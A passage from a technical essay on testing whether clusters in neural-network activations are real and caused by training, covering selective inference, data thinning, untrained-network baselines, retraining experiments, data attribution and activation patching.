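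The original method covers hierarchical clustering, including Ward's method. Chen and Witten (2022), in *Selective inference for k-means clustering*, extend it to k-means. They require every step of the algorithm to give the same assignments as on the observed data, because finding every sequence of assignments that leads to the same final clusters could take exponentially long. Extra conditions like this can make a test less likely to detect a real difference.

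In an example by Chen and Witten with 30 points from three real groups, the observed distance between two clusters is 4.37, and $S$ begins at 3.59. If each of the two clusters has ten points, the correction raises the p-value from about 2 × 10⁻²¹ to about 2 × 10⁻⁷, which is still strong evidence that the clusters differ.

These tests assume that the researcher chose the pair of clusters without looking at the data, so they don't allow for picking the two that look most distinct. *Selective inference for multiple pairs of clusters after K-means clustering* (2024) extends the k-means version to any number of clusters at once. *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (2023) gives a version for one coordinate at a time, which could help identify the channels in which two clusters differ.

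Vision activations fit the assumptions poorly. Many layers end in ReLU units, which produce many exact zeros, unlike a Gaussian. Patches of the same photograph are not independent. If the noise varies between directions, the researcher has to estimate its whole covariance matrix. Even a single $\sigma$ is hard to estimate, because it describes the spread around the true means, which are unknown. Gao and colleagues prove that the test still controls false positives in large samples when the estimate of $\sigma$ is too high, so a high estimate is safer, though it makes the test less sensitive.

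Even when the assumptions hold, a low p-value does not establish that there are separate groups. Suppose six images have true means of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and $\sigma$ is 0.2. For the clusters {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, the corrected p-value is practically zero. This is correct because the two clusters' true means average 2 and 5, but the images are evenly spaced.

### Data thinning

Neufeld, Dharamshi and colleagues proposed another remedy, data thinning, in 2023. It divides each activation into two parts instead of dividing the images into two sets. For a Gaussian value $x$ with known variance $\sigma^2$, the researcher draws independent noise $z$ with the same variance and computes

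$$x^{(1)}=x+z,\qquad x^{(2)}=x-z.$$

The covariance of the two parts is $\sigma^2-\sigma^2=0$, and because the values are Galussian, this means the parts are independent. The researcher clusters the images using the first part and runs an ordinary t-test on the second. Each image keeps the cluster it got from the first part, so the values being tested don't affect the clustering. For the 1,000 values from one Gaussian, $t$ would now lie between −2 and 2 about 95% of the time.

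Each part has twice the noise variance of the original, so groups that are close together may blur. Data thinning also depends heavily on the assumed $\sigma$. If the true value is 1 and the researcher assumes 0.5, the two parts have a correlation of 0.6, and $t$ is about 17. An overestimate makes the correlation negative and creates a difference in the opposite direction.

### Rerunning the analysis on random networks

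Groups can pass all these tests even if training did nothing to produce them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a way to check for this. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the photographs, because the researchers had deliberately made thousands of comparisons without correcting for their number.

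To apply the test to clusters, a researcher first chooses a number $T$ that measures the result, such as the AMI between the clusters and known classes. They compute $T$ for the trained network, then randomise the network $B$ times and rerun the whole method on each version. The p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+b}{B+1},$$

where $b$ is the number of randomised networks with a $T$ at least as high as the trained network's. If training made no difference to $T$, the trained network would be one of $B+1$ interchangeable networks, and its chance of ranking first would be $1/(B+1)$. Adding 1 to both numbers accounts for this.

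If the trained network has an AMI of 0.40 and 3 of 100 untrained networks reach that value, then $p$ = 4/101 = 0.040. With 20 untrained networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. Even 100 networks take little compute because they don't need to be trained.

Rerunning the whole method includes repeating any search for the best result. Suppose a researcher checks 50 clusters against 20 properties and reports the best match. If the researcher tested each of the 1,000 combinations separately and applied a standard correction for the number of tests, they would need at least 19,999 random networks to reach significance. It is much easier to define $T$ as the best match among all 1,000 combinations and repeat the search on each random network.

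*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to language models and replaces the clusters with simple classifiers trained on the activations. In one experiment, the classifiers used the activations of BERT, an early language model, to predict whether a film review was positive. At every layer, they were much more accurate than random guessing but not significantly more accurate than classifiers trained on 100 randomised versions of BERT. When the task was to identify parts of speech, only the classifiers trained on the middle layers did significantly better than those trained on the randomised versions.

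### Full, partial and checkpoint randomisation

The conclusion depends on how much of the trained network the baseline keeps. The table gives the explanation that each baseline can rule out.

| Baseline | What it keeps | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights throughout | Images and architecture | These two are enough to produce the result |
| Random weights in later layers only | Also the trained early layers | Trained early layers are enough |
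| Partially trained checkpoint | Everything learned up to that point | Early training is enough |
| Shuffled class labels when scoring | The trained network and its clusters | The clusters match the classes by chance |
| Random rotation of the activations | All Euclidean distances | Any choice of axes would give the result |

Partial randomisation is easy to misread because random layers can damage the information they receive from earlier layers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports an example with Pythia, another language model, in which classifiers predicted the location of a place from its name. The trained word vectors explained about 45% of the variation in location before the first layer and about 38% after passing through random layers. A trained network that merely preserved the original 45% would beat this baseline even if its later layers added nothing. A researcher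 should also compare the final layer with the input to the randomised layers.

Checkpoints from a single training run can show when a group appeared, but they share a training history, so counting 100 of them as 100 random networks would make the p-value meaningless. A valid p-value requires separate runs, each stopped at the same early point.

Rotating the activations can't test a k-means result, because k-means with Euclidean distance gives the same clusters before and after a rotation. $b$ therefore always equals $B$, and $p$ is always 1. Rotation is a sensible baseline for claims about individual channels, such as "channel 212 responds to watermarks".

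### NAVE against untrained networks and raw pixels

Boubekki, Fadel and Mair's tests of NAVE include an untrained network and a pixel baseline, SLIC, which divides a picture into regions by colour and position without using a network. The score is the hit rate for locating objects, which depends on how a segment is converted into a box. The outer box encloses the whole segment. The inner box, used for the scores in the earlier tables, is centred on the middle of the segment and extends only as far as the nearer edge in each direction. The table gives the hit rates for both boxes, in per cent, for the small transformer with k = 5 and for SLIC.

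| Source of the segments | VOC07 inner | VOC07 outer | COCO20k inner | COCO20k outer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, ImageNet | 68.7 | 74.9 | 64.1 | 70.0 |
| ViT-S, untrained | 45.2 | 52.9 | 48.0 | 57.2 |
| ViT-S, STL-10 | 44.2 | 53.5 | 51.3 | 61.5 |
| ViT-S, chest X-rays | 42.8 | 49.4 | 42.7 | 50.9 |
| SLIC (pixels only) | 43.1 | 53.3 | 38.5 | 47.2 |

The claim that ImageNet training helped the small transformer locate objects is well supported. On VOC07, the trained network scores 23.5 points above the untrained one with inner boxes and 22.0 points above it with outer boxes. It also scores higher at k = 3 and k = 7. Boubekki and colleagues give a single score for the untrained network and don't report how much it varies between sets of random weights. A comparison with one random network can't give a p-value below 0.5, and reaching 0.05 would take at least 19 random networks. Still, random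 networks would have to vary enormously to explain a gap this large.

The VOC07 scores do not support the claim that training on STL-10 or X-rays helped. With inner boxes, both networks score slightly below the untrained one. The choice of photographs alone gives each score a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the 1.0-point deficit for STL-10 could easily be due to chance. On COCO20k, however, STL-10 training seems to raise the score by 3 or 4 points, while X-ray training lowers it by 5 or 6. One possible reason for the drop is that X-rays are grey, so a network can lose information about colour without doing worse in training.

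A score of 44 also isn't evidence that a network has learned about objects, because SLIC scores 43.1 on VOC07 from pixels alone. But the low scores don't show that the STL-10 and X-ray networks learned nothing. The X-ray network may have learned a great deal about lungs, which a test based on boxes around horses and cars can't measure.

On COCO20k, the untrained network beats SLIC by about 10 points with either kind of box. The architecture may explain this gap, but so may the clustering algorithm, since SLIC favours compact regions and NAVE's k-means doesn't. A better pixel baseline would apply the same k-means, with the same k, to the raw colours.

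Using the true box to choose the best segment raises all these scores. If each segment had an independent 10% chance of matching an object, the best of five would match 41% of the time, and the best of ten 65%. Boubekki and colleagues argue that the gap between NAVE and SLIC shows that this selection can't explain NAVE's good results. That is reasonable for a gap of over 20 points, but the number of candidates could matter for smaller gaps. One k-means cluster can form several unconnected segments, each of them a candidate, so a network with more scattered clusters has more candidates even with the same k.

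### The missing baseline for the larger transformer

The larger transformer, ViT-B, scored 44.1 on VOC07 after ImageNet training, slightly below the untrained small transformer. Boubekki and colleagues suspect that it contains spurious concepts, which they attribute to the model being too large for the task. Size alone can't be the reason, because a ViT-B trained with DINOv2 scored 63.8. But it had a much larger training set and a different training task, so their explanation could still be right for ImageNet training.

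Alternatively, as before, ViT-B may separate objects in a way that NAVE misses. A few dominant coordinates or unusually long patch activations could hide the separation. NAVE may also be clustering the wrong vectors. In the usual design of a vision transformer trained on labels, the output layer uses a separate vector for the whole image. The final patch vectors, which NAVE clusters, do not affect the output, so training does not directly keep them well organised. The small transformer may share this design and still scores well, so the design can be only part of the explanation.

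Both explanations predict a low score, so a low score doesn't favor one over the other. A more useful test would be to train a simple classifier to distinguish object patches from background patches using ViT-B's activations. If it did much better than the same classifier using activations from an untrained ViT-B, the trained model's activations would contain information that NAVE missed.

Without a score for an untrained ViT-B, we can't tell whether training helped. If the untrained model scored 30, ImageNet training would have added 14 points. If it scored 45, training would have made no visible difference, and if it scored 55, training would have made the clusters match objects less well. The untrained ViT-S is no substitute, because the number of dimensions and layers can affect the clusters even when the weights are random.

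### Real groups that come from pixels, architecture or labels

A real group in the activations doesn't necessarily show that the network learned anything from its training images, because the group may already be present in the pixels. For example, X-rays from two hospitals could differ in brightness, and the activations of almost any network would preserve the difference. A quick check is to cluster the raw pixels, or a few simple measurements such as average colour and contrast.

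The architecture can also create groups. Convolutional networks usually add a border of zeros around the image. Suppose every pixel of a blank image has the value 1, and a filter averages each 3 × 3 neighbourhood. The result is 1 in the interior, 6/9 = 0.67 along the edges and 4/9 = 0.44 in the corners. K-means with k = 3 would separate the patches perfectly into interior, edge and corner clusters. An untrained network adds the same border, so comparing against one would show that the clusters come from the architecture and not from the training data.

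In a network trained on labels, groups may simply reproduce the labels. Papyan, Han and Donoho described an extreme form of this, neural collapse, in 2020. They continued to train classifiers after these had stopped making errors on the training images. In the last hidden layer, the activations of each class drew closer and closer to their class mean. After centring, the means of the $C$ classes also approached equal lengths and equal angles. If $u_1,\dots,u_C$ are the centred means scaled to unit length, they add up to zero, and every pair has the same cosine similarity $c$. So

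$$0=\Big\lVert\sum_{i=1}^{C}u_i\Big\rVert^2=C+C(C-1)\,c,\qquad c=-\frac{1}{C-1}.$$

With ten classes, $c$ is −0.11 for every pair, so cats are no closer to dogs than to trucks. A map of such activations shows ten compact clusters, and the silhouette score is close to 1. An untrained network would not produce such clusters, so they come from training. But they mainly reflect the labels the network received. Because the clusters are all equally far apart, any pattern in their arrangement on a t-SNE map would be an artifact.

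Collapse is rarely complete, and the variation that remains within each label can be informative. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu reported in 2023 training a network on CIFAR-10 with five labels, each covering two of the ten original classes. By clustering the activations, they recovered the ten classes with 93% accuracy on test images. The weaker match between clusters and finer classes in Nguyen and Kornblith's VGG-16 is a similar result.

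This finer structure is easy to miss because the silhouette rule tends to merge subgroups, as it did with the breeds of dogs and cats. Clustering each labelled class separately avoids the problem. An untrained network is still needed as a baseline, since two subclasses may differ in something as simple as background colour.

### Whether untrained networks are too demanding a baseline

One objection to using random networks as a baseline is that they preserve many differences in colour and texture. A trained network may use the same information, so it seems unfair to dismiss a group because it also appears in an untrained network.

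The objection is right about the grouping claim. If the trained and untrained networks both separate riders from grass, the trained network's activations still contain those groups, and the network may use them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the same point about parts of speech. The layers that failed the test still contain the part-of-speech information, much of which is already available from the individual words. But a claim about training is about what training added, which should be measured as the difference from the untrained network.

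The difference between a trained network's score and an untrained one's can understate what training did. If the untrained network already scores 95%, training can add at most 5 points. Training may also replace one kind of structure with another that scores equally well. For example, both networks might score 45 at locating a rider, the untrained one by the colour of a jacket and the trained one by the shape of a person. Comparing their clusters image by image, or repeating the test on grey photographs, could reveal this change.

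An untrained network is too weak a baseline for claims about particular training data. The ImageNet-trained ViT-S beats it easily, but a network trained on a million photographs that contain no people might too.

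## Causal tests on training data, images and activations

A researcher needs to train a second network on a dataset without photographs of people to find out whether those photographs produced a person cluster. Testing whether the original network uses the cluster instead requires editing its input images or its activations after training.

### Retraining with one change

The researcher changes one property of the training set and keeps its size, the architecture and the training recipe the same. They train several networks with different random seeds in each condition, run the same cluster analysis on all of them, and compare the difference between conditions with the variation between seeds.

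When a researcher removes images and retrains the model, the rest of the training procedure should stay the same. If 2,000 of 10,000 images are removed and the model still trains for 50 passes in batches of 100, the number of weight updates falls from 5,000 to 4,000. Replacing the removed images keeps it at 5,000. The loss function should stay the same too. When Nguyen and Kornblith trained a ResNet-50 on the same images and labels but with squared error instead of the usual cross-entropy, clusters in the last few layers matched finer classes less well.

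The researcher should also fix the layer, the distance measure, k and the outcome before looking at any results. Someone who tries five layers and four values of k makes 20 comparisons. If these were independent and the change had no effect, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes a benchmark for language models that changes one property of the training text at a time. Every fact in the benchmark is fictitious, so a model can only have learned it from the documents that state it. Similarly, a vision model can only have learned an artificial watermark from the training images that contain it. But an artificial mark may be much easier to learn than a natural feature such as a chest drain, so a result for one may not hold for the other.

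### A hypothetical example

Suppose a researcher has 10,000 chest X-rays, half of them negative for pneumonia, and wants to know whether X-rays with a watermark form their own cluster because the watermark predicts the label. The researcher trains five networks on each of three versions of the dataset, clusters the same 1,000 held-out X-rays, half of which have a watermark, and computes the adjusted mutual information (AMI) between the clusters and the presence of the watermark. The numbers are invented.

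| Training set | AMI for five seeds | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark on all negative images | 0.41, 0.35, 0.46, 0.38, 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Watermark on half of each label | 0.33, 0.25, 0.30, 0.36, 0.26 | 0.30 |
| No watermark | 0.28, 0.31, 0.24, 0.30, 0.27 | 0.28 |

The first two training sets contain equally many watermarks, so the difference of 0.10 between them measures the effect of the link with the label. The standard deviations between seeds are 0.041 and 0.046, which gives a standard error of

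$$\sqrt{\frac{0.041^2}{5}+\frac{0.046^2}{5}}\approx 0.028$$

and a 95% confidence interval from about 0.04 to 0.16. A permutation test agrees. There are 252 ways to divide these ten networks into two groups of five, and only four of them give a difference at least this large in either direction, so p = 0.016. With three networks per condition there are only 20 ways, and the lowest possible p-value is 0.10.

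The difference between the second and third training sets is 0.02, with an interval from about −0.04 to 0.08. The study therefore doesn't show whether watermarks that predict nothing have any effect. Even networks trained without watermarks reach 0.28, perhaps because a black box changes the pixels enough for almost any network to respond to it.

Clustering 100,000 held-out X-rays instead of 1,000 would hardly narrow these intervals, because the uncertainty comes mostly from the small number of networks.

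### Reshuffled labels

Nguyen and Kornblith's main experiment on training data kept the images fixed and changed which of them shared a label. Shuffling the finer classes among the 13 superclasses made those finer classes much easier to recover from the clusters. The improvement appeared at layers throughout VGG-16 and ResNet-50. Nguyen and Kornblith also ran the experiment on the dataset with 17 superclasses.

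Relabelling the same images can therefore substantially change the result of a cluster analysis, although some of the improvement probably occurs because unrelated classes are easier to separate.

Testing both networks on both groupings doesn't solve the problem. The standard network has an unfair advantage on the shuffled groups because its labels already separate a bird from a piece of furniture. The shuffled network has the same advantage on the birds, because its labels separate most of them.

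A better reference is a network trained on the same images without labels. In an invented example, shuffling raises the AMI of the supervised networks from 0.20 to 0.60, while the network trained without labels scores 0.25 on the original groups and 0.45 on the shuffled ones. About 0.20 of the supervised networks' 0.40 rise would come from the easier test, and the rest from the labels.

In another experiment, Nguyen and Kornblith avoided the problem by using the same test images in both conditions. They trained ResNet-50s on BREEDS images with either the finer labels or only the superclass labels, then clustered the activations for four other collections: flowers, aerial photographs, pets and cars. The finer labels usually improved purity only slightly. The exception was the pets, whose breeds overlap with the finer classes in two of the training sets. In this experiment, the labels seem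 to have had a clear effect mainly on the kinds of image they described. Four collections provide only modest evidence, but it is close to the kind needed to support a claim about training data.

### Watermarks on chest X-rays

Boubekki and colleagues applied NAVE to ResNet-50s they had trained to detect pneumonia. They used X-rays from a single hospital, so the networks couldn't use differences between hospitals as a shortcut. In a second version of the training set, they added a small black box at a random position to every negative image. They trained on both versions, with and without augmentation (random changes to the images, such as their colour or orientation). For each network, they fitted k-means with k = 10 to the activations of 200 images. They illustrate the results on two negative X-rays, each with and without a watermark.

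For networks trained without watermarks, the segmentations showed the lungs, in more detail if training included augmentation. Adding a watermark near the liver of one patient did not visibly change the segmentation. Adding one on the right lung of the other patient changed it, especially for the network trained with augmentation.

When the network was trained with watermarks but no augmentation, the segmentations showed little except the watermark and the part of the abdomen below the lungs. Augmentation greatly reduced this effect. Boubekki and colleagues conclude that a network always detects a watermark that can serve as a shortcut, and that robust training may preserve the network's ability to separate other parts of the image.

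The design changes the training images directly and crosses that change with augmentation, which few cluster studies do. But two X-rays are too few to support a word like "always", and the paper reports no comparison between seeds. Repeating the analysis on hundreds of X-rays would show how often a cluster coincides with the watermark.

Every negative image had a watermark, so the experiment also can't separate the effect of seeing watermarks from the effect of watermarks predicting the label. A condition with watermarks on half the images with each label, as in the hypothetical study, would separate the two.

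The explanation based on position is also uncertain. Boubekki and colleagues suggest that a network overlooks a watermark unless it covers something important for the prediction. But the two positions were on X-rays of different patients, and a black box on a lung also hides part of the lung. Moving the same box around one X-ray would be a better test.

They remark that the clusters are disproportionately large compared with the watermark, which may be an artifact of resolution. The last block of a ResNet-50 produces a 7 × 7 grid for a 224 × 224 pixel image, so each position covers 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels. A 10 × 10 pixel box covers 100 pixels, so its cluster would be about ten times as large even if it occupied a single position.

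The missing organs could be an artifact too. If the watermark accounts for much of the variance, k-means may split it across several of the ten clusters and merge the lungs with their surroundings, even though the activations still distinguish them. Training a simple classifier to recognise lung patches from the activations would show whether the activations do distinguish them.

### Coloured patches on cats and dogs

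Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Cluster Paths*, planted a shortcut and then broke it. They trained a small convolutional network on the cats and dogs of CIFAR-10. Each cat had a red patch with 90% probability, and each dog had a blue one. They clustered the activations of 10,000 images at four layers, using k = 2 for the first three and k = 3 for the last, and recorded the sequence of clusters for each image. They call this sequence a cluster path. Three paths covered nearly all the images:

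| Cats | Dogs | Patch colours |
|---|---|---|
| 52 | 4,526 | 4,576 blue, 2 red |
| 4,531 | 41 | 4,567 red, a few others |
| 416 | 431 | A mixture of other colours |

The images whose patch had the wrong colour are the most informative. Only two images in the first row lacked a blue patch, so at least 50 of the row's 52 cats had one. The network's activations therefore grouped these cats with the dogs. A table that counted cats and dogs without recording patch colour would have looked like good evidence that the network had learned to tell the animals apart.

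Kroeger and Bindschaedler then tested the same network on images with random patch colours. Accuracy fell from 96.5% to 54%, and path purity fell from 0.96 to 0.54. The fall in accuracy is strong evidence that the network's predictions depended on patch colour, because randomising the colours left the animals unchanged.

The fall in purity is weaker evidence, because clusters that follow patch colour must stop matching the animals once the colours are random. Clusters of raw pixels from the patch region would show the same fall.

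The experiment also doesn't show that training on predictive patches created the colour clusters. An untrained network, or one trained on cats and dogs without patches, might separate red patches from blue ones too. Testing whether the training data created the clusters requires a comparison with networks trained on randomly coloured patches. Kroeger and Bindschaedler describe cluster paths as correlational, not causal.

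Their claim that the network learned only the colours and no animal features is slightly too strong. If they tested it on all 2,000 CIFAR-10 test images of cats and dogs, a network that ignored the animals would score 50% on random patches, give or take 1.1 points. The network's score of 54% suggests it had learned a little about the animals.

### Comparing whole datasets

NAVE's comparison of ImageNet, STL-10 and chest X-rays is much less controlled than the watermark experiment. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, while STL-10 has 5,000 labelled ones, each only 96 pixels square. The X-rays differ from both in subject and colour, and are labelled by disease. Boubekki and colleagues took their ImageNet networks from the PyTorch library, so the training recipe may also have differed.

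STL-10's photographs come from ImageNet, so subject matter may be one of the smaller differences between these two datasets. The number of images is a more likely reason for the STL-10 network's low score.

Training networks on versions of ImageNet that each change one property would separate these explanations. One network could train on only 5,000 of the photographs, another on all of them in greyscale, and a third on a set of the original size with the photographs of people replaced by others. A network trained on X-rays differs from one trained on ImageNet in too many other ways to isolate the effect of leaving out people.

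In *idSCD*, Gobeajă, Hodoroagă and colleagues (2026) use a more controlled comparison for text classifiers. They train one model on several datasets and another on all but one of them. They then calculate how the two models' associations between words and labels differ, and compare that difference with the associations in a model trained only on the omitted dataset. This identified the omitted dataset perfectly in their tests.

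The method of analysis may have contributed to this result. Gobeajă and colleagues set a word's associations to zero in a model's table if their software did not select that word for that model. Two tables could therefore match partly because they contain the same words, even if the models had learned nothing distinctive about those words. Comparing only words that appear in every table would remove this possibility.

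### Predicting what retraining would show

Training many networks is often too expensive, so researchers have developed ways to predict the result, known as training-data attribution. Each training image has a weight $w_i$, which is 1 in the actual training run and 0 if the researcher leaves the image out. If $f$ is the measured quantity, then for small changes

$$f(w)\approx f(\mathbf{1})+\sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}(w_i-1).$$

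The derivative $\partial f/\partial w_i$ is the influence of image $i$. If three photographs have influences of 0.02, 0.01 and −0.005, the formula predicts that leaving out all three will lower $f$ by 0.025.

Researchers test such predictions by removing random subsets of the data, retraining, and computing the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes. This correlation, called the linear datamodeling score, measures only the order of the changes, so predictions that are all ten times too small can still score 1.

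Many methods approximate the derivative of a model's loss with respect to the weight given to each training example, but they do poorly on neural networks. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) calculate it exactly by working backwards through every training step. They used it to predict a ResNet-9's loss on individual test images when random 1% subsets of its CIFAR-10 training set were removed. The predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the true losses, compared with 0.25 for the best earlier methods.

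Part of that gap may arise because the methods predict different things. Earlier methods predict the average result over random seeds, so they cannot predict the variation between seeds. If changes to the data produce a variance of 1 and the seeds a variance of 3, even a perfect prediction of the average has a correlation of only $\sqrt{1/4}=0.5$ with the results of single runs. MAGIC fixes the starting weights and the order of the images, and predicts how the result of that run would change with the training data. Estimating a training-data effect, which is an average over seeds, would require repeating the calculation for several seeds. Ilyas and Engstrom make the same point.

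MAGIC needs a separate backward pass through training for each quantity, so explaining thousands of predictions takes a lot of compute. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* reduces the compute by using each pass to measure a combination of predictions. It reports better results than other computationally practical methods for a ResNet-9 and a language model with 92 million parameters. Compute may be less of a problem for a cluster study, which may need only one or two quantities.

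But cluster membership is a poor choice for that quantity. When the weights of the training images change slightly, each test image usually stays in its cluster and only occasionally jumps to another, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. A researcher could instead use the distance between the average activations of two fixed sets of test images, one with people and one without.

### When many images teach the same thing

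High accuracy for random 1% subsets doesn't guarantee accuracy for the removal of a whole group. Suppose that the overlap between a cluster and the people in the test photographs is

$$f(n)=\frac{n}{n+1{,}000},$$

where $n$ is the number of training photographs with people. With 19,000 such photographs, the overlap is 0.95. Each has an influence of 0.0000025, so the formula predicts that removing all of them will lower the overlap by 0.05. In fact it falls by 0.95, to zero. Yet if the researcher removes only 190 of them, the predicted and actual changes agree to within about 1%.

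This kind of redundancy might explain a result by Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023). In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, they used TRAK, an attribution method, to find the images that contributed most to a concept in a network's activations. Removing the top 10,000 images and retraining did not change the concept's location in the network or how sparsely the activations encoded it. They regard this as some evidence of convergence, meaning that the network learns the concept in the same way without those images.

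TRAK may also have picked the wrong images, or the two measures may have been too coarse to detect a change. Removing progressively larger groups of images would help distinguish redundancy from a failure of attribution. If removing the top-ranked images weakened the concept much sooner than removing random ones, the ranking would be informative.

### Plausible attributions

Researchers sometimes judge an attribution by whether the top-ranked training images look relevant, which is a weak test. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) compares attribution methods for image generators. For a generated picture of skateboarding, every method returned skateboarding scenes, including methods that measure only visual similarity and use no information about the generator. The similarity methods did relatively badly at finding training images whose removal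 changed the output. The training images nearest to a cluster can be just as misleading.

A test may also retrain only part of the system. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) studies networks that recognise individual animals in photographs. It distinguishes an animal's contribution to the network's activations from its effect on a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a concept from those activations. To measure the effect on the probe, the method removes all images of one animal, refits the probe and records the change in its performance. If the network is not retrained, the result shows which animals the probe depends on, but not which animals caused the network to represent the concept.

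Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, trace predictions to regions within training images. They added a red square to the training photographs of sheep in a task with sheep and cows. The network then often misclassified sheep without the square as cows. Grad-CAM, which highlights important regions of a test image, mostly highlighted the sheep and could not highlight the square, which was absent from the test image. Their method identified training images of sheep with the square and highlighted mainly the square.

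Like Grad-CAM, a cluster analysis of ordinary test photographs would miss a shortcut that appears in none of them, because no cluster could consist of images with that shortcut.

Bacha and George checked their maps on CIFAR-10 by keeping only the most influential pixels of a training image, replacing the rest with the dataset average, and training for one more step on the modified image. Keeping the most influential 20% of pixels lowered the loss on the test image by 0.08 on average, whereas keeping a random 20% raised it by 0.08. With 70% of the pixels, the difference was no longer clear. The test supports using the maps to predict the effect of one more training step, but it is weaker evidence about which pixels mattered over the whole of training, since the network may have learned a lot from an image early on and have little left to learn from it at the end.

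### Editing the images

A cluster may have no effect on the model's output even if the training data clearly caused it. The simplest test is to change the feature in the image and see whether the model's answer changes. Giving the patch a random colour, as Kroeger and Bindschaedler did, is a good edit because the patch keeps its size and position. Another edit came from the activation atlas: adding a baseball to an image of a grey whale changed the model's answer to great white shark.

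Editing an image can itself change a model's prediction, so the test needs a control. Suppose a researcher digitally removes the drains from 200 X-rays, and the average predicted probability of a collapsed lung falls from 0.82 to 0.55. Retouching an equally large area of the same lungs, away from the drain, lowers it from 0.82 to 0.78. The drain accounts for about 0.23 of the fall and the retouching for 0.04. Adding drains to X-rays without them would test whether the predicted probability rises.

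The result would show that the model uses drains, but not that it uses the cluster of drain images at a particular layer, because information about the drain may reach the output by a route that the clustered activations don't capture. Testing whether the model uses the cluster requires changing the activations themselves.

### Removing or swapping a direction

If two clusters have means $m_A$ and $m_B$, the direction that separates them is

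$$v=\frac{m_A-m_B}{\lVert m_A-m_B\rVert}.$$

To remove the difference, the researcher gives every activation the same value along $v$, for example the average $\bar c$, and lets the network compute its output from there:

$$x'=x-(v\cdot x-\bar c)\,v$$

Researchers can also swap activation values between images, which is a form of activation patching. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes the general technique as forcing part of a model to take the value it would have had for a different input. In subspace patching, researchers replace only the part of an activation along one or more directions.

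Suppose $v$ = (0.6, 0.8) and an X-ray with a drain has the activation (2, 5). Its value along $v$ is 5.2, while an X-ray without a drain has the value 1.2. To match that lower value, the researcher subtracts 4$v$ from the first activation, which gives (−0.4, 1.8) and leaves everything perpendicular to $v$ unchanged. If the model uses this direction to recognise a collapsed lung, the predicted probability should fall.

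Almost any large change to the activations can affect the output, so the researcher repeats the test with random directions, moving each activation the same distance, 4. If fewer than 5 of 100 random directions have at least as large an effect, the usual formula gives a p-value below 0.05.

However, random directions are a weak control. In 384 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.05 with the direction the output depends on, so moving along it changes the output very little. A direction with high variance in the data may have a larger effect for reasons unrelated to drains. Directions that separate other pairs of clusters, or the leading principal components, are better controls.

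The difference between two means can also combine several features. Suppose a drain adds 3 to the first coordinate and lying down adds 2 to the second. If 90% of patients with drains are lying down and 10% of the others are, the difference between the means is (3, 1.6). Swapping values along this direction also changes the information about posture. Among patients in the same posture, the difference between the means is (3, 0).

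Even removing the right direction may not remove the feature cleanly. Suppose an activation is $a(1,0)+b(0.6,0.8)$, where $a$ represents a drain and $b$ represents something else, and a later layer recovers $a$ by taking the dot product with (1, −0.75). Setting the value along (1, 0) to zero leaves (0, 0.8$b$), so the later layer computes −0.6$b$ for the drain instead of zero. This interference occurs when features' directions are not perpendicular, and it may change the output.

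### How patching can mislead

Subspace patching can change a model's output even when the model does not normally use the patched information. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* calls this an interpretability illusion and reports that it affects single directions as well as larger subspaces.

In a two-dimensional example, the first coordinate is 1 for X-rays with a drain and −1 for the others, but later layers ignore it. The second coordinate determines the output but is 0 for every real X-ray. The model therefore doesn't use the drain.

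Now a researcher patches along $v=(1,1)/\sqrt2$. The X-ray with a drain has the activation (1, 0) and a value of 0.71 along $v$. The one without has (−1, 0) and a value of −0.71. Giving the second X-ray the first one's value moves it by 1.41 along $v$:

$$(-1,0)+1.41\times(0.71,0.71)\approx(0,1)$$

The second coordinate rises from 0 to 1, and the output changes. The direction distinguishes drains perfectly, and patching it affects the output, but these two results depend on different coordinates. The new activation, (0, 1), is also unlike any real image's activation.

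Copying the whole activation exposes the mistake in this example, because it gives (1, 0) and leaves the output unchanged. An effect from patching one direction is suspect if it disappears when the researcher copies the whole activation. The researcher can also split $v$ into the part that later layers ignore and the part that they use, and patch each separately. In this example, neither part has an effect on its own.

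The difference between cluster means is (2, 0), which points along the first coordinate only, so patching along it would have correctly shown no effect. The risk is greatest when researchers search for the direction with the largest effect on the output, because they are then more likely to pick directions like (1, 1). The risk is lower if they use the clusters to fix the direction beforehand.

### Redundant pathways

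Removing a direction can also have no effect even when the model uses it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* attributes many such failures to redundant pathways, which can compensate when a researcher disables one of them (the hydra effect).

Suppose two parts of a network, $a$ and $b$, both have the value 1 when an X-ray shows a drain, and the output is the larger of the two. Removing either part leaves the output at 1, so a researcher who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither mattered. Removing both changes the output to 0.

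Skip connections, which carry activations past a block of layers unchanged, make this more likely in ResNets and vision transformers. A cluster in one block's output may have a copy on the skip connection. Researchers are less likely to miss the effect if they test at several layers and remove the direction from several places at once. But larger interventions also do more damage in general, so the control interventions have to be equally large.

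If several pathways are each enough to produce the output, different researchers can find different causes for the same behaviour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that causal methods can even produce explanations for random networks. A positive result is therefore evidence that changing the tested activations can change the output, but not that the model has no other way of doing the task. Researchers should also run the same search on random networks.

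### Do activations reflect the inputs or the computation?

Some interpretability researchers doubt that studying the activations of one layer at a time can reveal how a model works. They argue that activations are transformed inputs, and that images contain far more structure than any model uses. Suppose a layer only rotates its input. Rotation preserves distances, so if X-rays from two hospitals formed two groups before the layer, they form the same two groups after it. The groups are real, but the model may not use the difference between the hospitals.

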